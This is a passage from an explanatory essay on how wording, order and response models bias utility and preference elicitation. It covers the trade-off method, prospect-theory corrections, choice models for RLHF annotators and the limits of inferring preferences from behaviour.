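| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 → 1,529 | 1,349 → 1,473 | 849 → 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 → 1,234 | 712 → 747 | 439 → 403 | 122 |

The guests' figures come from a 2015 study of one Hong Kong hotel and aren't the right answers for every user. But the order in which the rooms are listed shouldn't change anyone's answer, and swapping it roughly tripled the value GPT-4o placed on the view. Some smaller models consistently picked whichever room came first. Paraphrasing the options changed Llama's values a lot but Gemini's only a little.

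The models also placed a higher value on features with longer descriptions. When the researchers cut the explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the models' willingness to pay for the club fell by almost half. Adding praise for the boats and sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's value for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. This is partly sensible, because a club with breakfast is worth more than a club with no stated benefits. But a hotel could also exploit the effect to win bookings by writing more about its best features.

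Information about the user could make the models' choices extreme. After seeing three earlier choices in which the user took the more expensive room, the models valued club access 6 to 10 times as highly as before. When the instructions described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Real students might pay slightly more for free cancellation, especially if their plans could change.

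Researchers also use models in place of human respondents when they test elicitation methods, as in the investment study. Li and colleagues checked this substitution by having GPT-4 play the respondents. The methods that did well with simulated respondents generally did well with real ones when the questions were about articles or email addresses, but not when they were about the ethics of stealing bread.

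Even when researchers recruit real people online, some of the answers may come from a model. Brooksby and Morozova (2025) registered a trial in October, *The What, When and Why of AI Use*, to study how this affects preference experiments. Half the participants would have a chat window with a language model beside the tasks, which include pricing lotteries and dividing money with another person. The registration describes some findings, but it dates from before the trial began, and the registry lists no data or paper. At its planned size, the trial could miss shifts in people's answers smaller than about half a standard deviation.

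## Can better questions or better models of the respondent remove the effects?

A developer who knows that answers shift with wording, order and format can design questions in which the bias cancels out, correct the answers afterwards, use a more realistic response model, or teach people to answer as the existing model assumes. Each approach depends on a different assumption about how people answer.

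### Questions in which the bias cancels out

Showing people both a high and a low suggestion, as in the apartment study, removes the bias only if the two shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method, which puts the same bias into two questions and subtracts one from the other to cancel it.

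In one experiment, finance researchers imagined investing in a foreign country before an election. Their existing investment would pay 80,000 German marks if candidate 1 won and 100,000 if candidate 2 won. A new investment would pay 10,000 if candidate 1 won and more if candidate 2 won.

1. Each researcher named the payment under candidate 2 that would make the new investment exactly as attractive as the existing one. The average was about 215,000.
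2. That person's answer then replaced the 100,000 in the existing investment, and they answered again. The average was about 345,000.
3. Two more rounds gave averages of about 503,000 and 709,000.

Suppose these averages were one person's answers, in thousands, and let p be the probability that candidate 2 wins. Indifference in the first round means

p × u(215) + (1 − p) × u(10) = p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(80),

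which rearranges to

p × [u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − p) × [u(80) − u(10)].

The next answer gives

p × [u(345) − u(215)] = (1 − p) × [u(80) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and p cancels. Going from 100,000 to 215,000 is worth as much to this person as going from 215,000 to 345,000. If 100,000 has utility 0 and 709,000 has utility 1, the three amounts in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

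Someone who weights probabilities unevenly, as in prospect theory, replaces p and 1 − p with other numbers. If they use the same numbers in every round, those numbers cancel too. The analyst doesn't need to know the probability, so Wakker and Deneffe told people only that candidate 1's party had been more successful in the past but was running a poor campaign. By the same algebra, it doesn't matter if the respondent counts the drop from 80,000 to 10,000 double, as long as they do so every time.

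Anything that changes between rounds doesn't cancel. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so one careless answer shifts all the later ones. The questions are also hard. In a second experiment, 54 students and medical residents chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude nine people who couldn't answer, left gaps or gave answers that implied they preferred less to more. They dropped another four because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last round. And the method needs outcomes that come in amounts, such as years or marks, so it can't directly measure the utility of business class.

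Twenty of the participants in the operations experiment also answered standard gambles. On a scale from 6 years to about 31, the trade-off method gave a survival time of about 11 years a utility of 0.25, while the standard gamble gave it 0.54. Loss aversion would push the standard gamble's figure up, but the trade-off questions always came first, so order may have contributed to the gap. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues later extended the trade-off method to also measure loss aversion (*Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*).

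### Asking again where a mistake would show

Wakker and Deneffe wanted analysts and clients to resolve inconsistencies together, and their method makes this fairly easy. For example, the analyst can repeat the exercise with a larger drop under candidate 1, chosen so that the first step goes from 100,000 straight to 345,000. To match the earlier answers, the next step should end at 709,000. If the client says 900,000, the two sets of answers conflict, and the analyst can show the client both.

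Most adaptive systems never ask a question that could reveal a conflict between answers. Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, in *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, describe two ways to add such questions to a method that narrows the upper and lower bounds on a curve, such as a utility function, with each answer. "Validation" adds questions at the final bounds. "Step-back" also adds some at the bounds from a few questions earlier, in case the respondent made a mistake then.

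They illustrated both with a simulated respondent who answered the first eight questions truthfully and the last four wrongly. Three validation questions produced one conflicting answer, which moved the estimate closer to the truth. Three step-back questions produced no conflict, so the estimate stayed wrong. Where the extra questions are placed matters, and three may not be enough.

When answers conflict, Bertani and colleagues look for the curve that contradicts as few of them as possible. That works well for occasional mistakes. But if a template slants most of the questions the same way, the answer that disagrees with the rest may be the only sound one, and this rule would tend to discard it. Asking the respondent to resolve the conflict avoids that.

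The traveller's utility for business class was 0.7, but after one leading question the assistant settled on a range of 0.4375 to 0.5. The assistant could check the upper bound by asking, in neutral wording, whether they would take business class for sure over an even chance of first class or coach. They would say yes, contradicting their first answer. The assistant could then show them both answers and ask which they stand by, but it would have to reword the original question or it might get the same mistake again. It should also avoid hinting at which answer to change, since most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed about their reversals gave way.

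### Correcting the answer afterwards

Often nobody can discuss conflicting answers with the respondent, for instance when a hospital uses utilities from an old survey. For such cases, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed keeping the ordinary questions and changing the formula that turns answers into utilities. They used prospect theory to interpret the answers but still used expected utility to choose the best option.

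The earlier example of a chronic illness, in which losses counted double, leads to a general formula. Let full health have utility 1, death 0 and the illness u, and let losses count L times as much as gains. Leaving out probability weighting, a patient who takes the illness as the reference point is indifferent when

p × (1 − u) = L × (1 − p) × u.

Solving for u gives

u = p / (p + L × (1 − p)).

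If L is 1, the formula reduces to u = p, the usual interpretation of a standard gamble. If L is 2.25 and the patient states a probability of 0.9, then u = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.225) = 0.8. Adding the probability weights from the 1992 version of prospect theory lowers u further, to about 0.65.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether the full correction removes the discrepancy between asking for a probability and asking for an amount. After the correction, the two methods agreed. This is good evidence for the correction because the researchers took the sizes of the biases from earlier research instead of choosing values that would close the gap, although both methods could still give the same wrong utility.

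The trade-off method offers another comparison, since loss aversion should cancel out of it. The table applies the simple formula, with L = 2.25, to the average standard-gamble answers in Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments. This is only a rough check, because correcting an average can give a different result from averaging corrected answers.

| Utility by trade-off method | Life years, standard gamble | Life years, corrected | Money, standard gamble | Money, corrected |
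|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The correction removes most of the gap for life years but overshoots for money, leaving two of the three figures further from the trade-off utilities than before. Matching those utilities would take an L of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 for money and 2.3 to 3.5 for life years, so a single constant taken from the literature doesn't suit both.

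The correction won't suit every patient either. Suppose the patient who stated 0.9 can have an operation with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. They should decline it at the stated utility of 0.9, but have it at the corrected utility of 0.8. If this patient isn't loss averse, the correction leads to advice to take a risk of death that they don't want to take.

The correction also has to be applied to the right kind of question. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) measured the utilities of two health states with 65 economics students, using five methods in sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory did better than expected utility when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, there was nothing to correct because the researchers found no violations of expected utility.

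This suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop offering a sure outcome. One of their questions asked people to compare a 35% chance of living with the illness and a chance r of full health, with death as the other outcome in both gambles. Under expected utility, the illness has a utility of r / 0.35 when someone is indifferent between the two, so indifference at r = 28% implies a utility of 0.8. If the 2005 result holds in general, no correction is necessary, but it comes from one group of students and only two health states.

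### A more realistic response model

Prospect theory adds little when a traveller picks one of three flights and no gamble is involved. The problem there is a context effect, in which the third flight can change how the traveller chooses between the other two. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with a model that predicts such effects from fixed utilities.

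Their approach comes from computational rationality, a theory in which people choose as well as they can with limited and noisy mental processing. In the model, a person has a rough impression of how good each option is. They also compare the options one attribute at a time, judging which is cheaper or faster, or whether the two are about equal, and these judgments are sometimes wrong. They then combine both kinds of evidence and pick the option that seems best.

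This explains why adding a worse flight can make a similar one more popular. In the earlier example, flight B was both cheaper and faster than the third flight. A traveller who isn't sure how good B is can reasonably take this as evidence that B is good. Flight A was cheaper than the third flight but slower, so the comparison gives no such clear evidence for A. More people choose B although nobody's utilities have changed, and a system that models this effect can allow for it when inferring those utilities.

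The calculations are too slow to run directly, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated choices to approximate them. A second version of the model also learned from data how the available options change the weight people give each attribute. They compared both versions with Bradley–Terry and two of its context-sensitive variants on four datasets of real choices, about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties.

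On three of the four datasets, the second version predicted held-out choices significantly better than all the existing models. Its total prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) was 4% to 6% lower than Bradley–Terry's. On the car data, it improved on Bradley–Terry by only about 1%, and one of the existing variants did better than the second version. The researchers suspect they had too few sets of cars to train the networks properly.

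The new model improved the inferred utilities much more than it improved predictions of choices. In the voting-district study, some people had picked the more compact of two districts, and small groups had separately ranked whole sets of districts. Utilities inferred from the paired choices with Bradley–Terry put about 58% of district pairs in the same order as the rankings, compared with 50% for guessing. The first version of the new model reached about 81%. So a model can predict choices almost as well as another and still infer much worse utilities. But people may largely agree about which shapes are compact, and it's less clear how well the result carries over to matters of taste.

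The model also worked with few questions. De Peuter and colleagues replayed the recorded answers of 75 people and let each model pick 25 questions per person. Both new versions predicted the remaining choices better from the first answer on.

The model's only inputs are the options' attributes, so it can't distinguish "80% on time" from "20% late", and a framing effect would still end up in the utilities. It also needs the same number of options in every question. De Peuter and colleagues say that for language model outputs, it would have to include how people read and interpret the text, which it currently ignores.

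### Estimating the error along with the utility

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their choices between risky options about 75% to 85% of the time. Their method estimates how inconsistent a person is along with that person's utility function. It adds one number, σ, to the logistic formula:

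P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(EU(A) − EU(B)) / σ)).

A small σ means the person nearly always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility (EU), and a very large one means they choose almost at random. The method searches for the utility function and the σ that make the recorded answers most probable. It requires only that more money is never worse, that each extra unit adds no more than the one before, and that utility doesn't rise too steeply, so it doesn't need to assume a particular formula for the utility function. Chen and Liu proved that, under certain conditions on the lotteries, the estimate approaches the true function as the answers accumulate. They also tried the method on a simulated decision maker.

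Chen and Liu point out that choices alone reveal only the ratio of utility to σ. Someone who picks A 73% of the time could have a utility gap of 1 and a σ of 1, or a gap of 0.1 and a σ of 0.1. Fixing the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 sets the scale, but only by convention.

The method also assumes that errors favour neither option, so it doesn't detect slanted questions. Suppose someone reads a series of questions worded like the "die" version of the disease problem and takes the gamble 78% of the time, matching the share of students who chose it. If each extra life saved adds no more utility than the last, this person's utility for the sure program must be at least as high as for the gamble, so the model can predict that they take the gamble at most 50% of the time. A system using the model could conclude that the person is indifferent or answering at random, when they are responding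 quite consistently to the wording.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

The remaining approach keeps the response model fixed and changes how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests this with clips of a delivery vehicle moving across a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a marker. Participants learned these values before comparing any clips, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value.

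There are at least two sensible ways to judge such a clip. The partial return is the sum of the points earned within it, and most RLHF methods assume that people compare these sums. The regret is how much the decisions in the clip cost compared with the best possible play. (In the minimax method, regret measured the shortfall of a whole option. Here it measures the shortfall of a series of moves.)

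Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the marker, so the best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. In a hypothetical pair of clips, it makes three moves.

| | Points in the clip | Moves left to the marker | Best final score from there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away, collecting two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 8 | −1 + 42 = 41 | 4 |
| Drives towards the marker | −3 | 2 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |

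The first clip is better by partial return, and the second is better by regret. If annotators judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it will treat their preference for the second clip as evidence of points that aren't there, and may learn the wrong values.

The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the figure. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of these measures. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

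| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return than controls? | Closer to regret than controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

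Developers can't display the figures in practice, because anyone who could calculate them would already know what people value. Training is feasible but tiring. Teaching people to calculate regret had no significant effect on their answers when they then had to learn a new game about a spaceship. They reported more trouble concentrating than people trained on partial return. Untrained people's answers were also already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

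Changing the question takes little effort, but the effect was small. The tests also compared individual answers instead of people, and with nine people per group, a few unusual participants could have affected the result. In a follow-up with 10 people per group, the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points. It moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which wasn't the intended one.

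The ultimate aim was to learn better values, and the results on that were mostly encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a reward function to each group's answers and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving. In the original game, both reworded questions did better than the neutral one. Training people to use partial return backfired in that game, even though their answers matched the assumed model much better. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which can make the true rewards hard to identify.

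### Clarifying the question or fitting people to the algorithm

The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the points so far or to the quality of the driving. Telling people which one to judge clarifies the question, as when a survey specifies whether "income" means before or after tax. This distorts nothing as long as the algorithm works out what the answers leave out. In the example, an annotator asked about immediate outcomes picks the clip with the coins. The algorithm learns that coins are worth having, and can still calculate that driving to the marker is worth more.

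The new question causes problems when it leaves out something people care about. Suppose a travel assistant shows a traveller two half-finished itineraries and asks which has gone better so far. The traveller picks the cheaper one, even though they dislike it because it includes a night in an airport that frightens them. If nothing in the system's record represents fear, no later calculation can recover it. The answer to "Which do you prefer?" would have reflected that fear, even though the model couldn't have explained the answer.

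When people's answers match the model more closely, they may be expressing the same values more clearly, or they may have dropped whatever didn't fit. The researchers could tell these cases apart in the driving experiments because they had taught people the point values, but that check isn't available for real preferences. Filtering out inconsistent annotators raises the same problem.

One safeguard is to collect both kinds of answer, because a system learns more from both than from either alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. Winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret. Most language model training currently treats each response as a single step, where the two measures largely coincide, so the distinction matters more for systems that act over many steps.

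### Different preferences, the same answers

All four approaches need a way to tell a preference from a bias. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They split an explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and a rule for turning those wants into actions. Many different combinations of wants and rules produce exactly the same actions.

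Suppose a traveller books a punctual $300 flight over a cheaper, less punctual one every time. They might value punctuality and choose well. They might prefer to save money and always pick the flight they like less. Or they might have no preference and book the $300 flight out of habit. All three explanations predict every booking, so we can't tell which is right by observing more bookings.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The description of someone who always does the opposite of what they want is only one minus sign longer than that of someone who always chooses well. A true description of a person would have to include all their quirks, so it may well be more complicated than both.

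A common reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that modest assumptions rule out implausible explanations, such as the traveller getting it wrong every time. Choosing between plausible explanations is harder. The patient who stated 0.9 could have a utility of 0.9 and no loss aversion, 0.8 with an L of 2.25, or 0.69 with an L of 4. Asking the same kind of question about other illnesses won't show which is right, because for any L there is a set of utilities that fits all the answers.

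Other data can narrow this down if we accept its assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) considers two such assumptions. One is that people are close to optimal. The other is that what people want in some tasks is already known, so the system can learn their typical mistakes there and look for them elsewhere. The driving game would provide such tasks, though someone's mistakes with a toy vehicle may not resemble their mistakes about surgery. If trade-off questions are as free of loss aversion as the theory implies, they could provide a separate estimate of the patient's utilities, and therefore of L.

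Even an exact value of L wouldn't settle whether the patient should have the operation. If their loss aversion is a mistake that they would want corrected, the utility is 0.8 and they should have the operation. If they really would mind losing their current life more than they would enjoy a cure, their answer of 0.9 is a better guide and they should decline. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which parts of a person's behaviour reflect what they want, and that no amount of observation can supply them. The doctor can ask the patient, but the reply is one more piece of behaviour, and it may depend on whether the doctor calls the feeling "loss aversion" or "caution".
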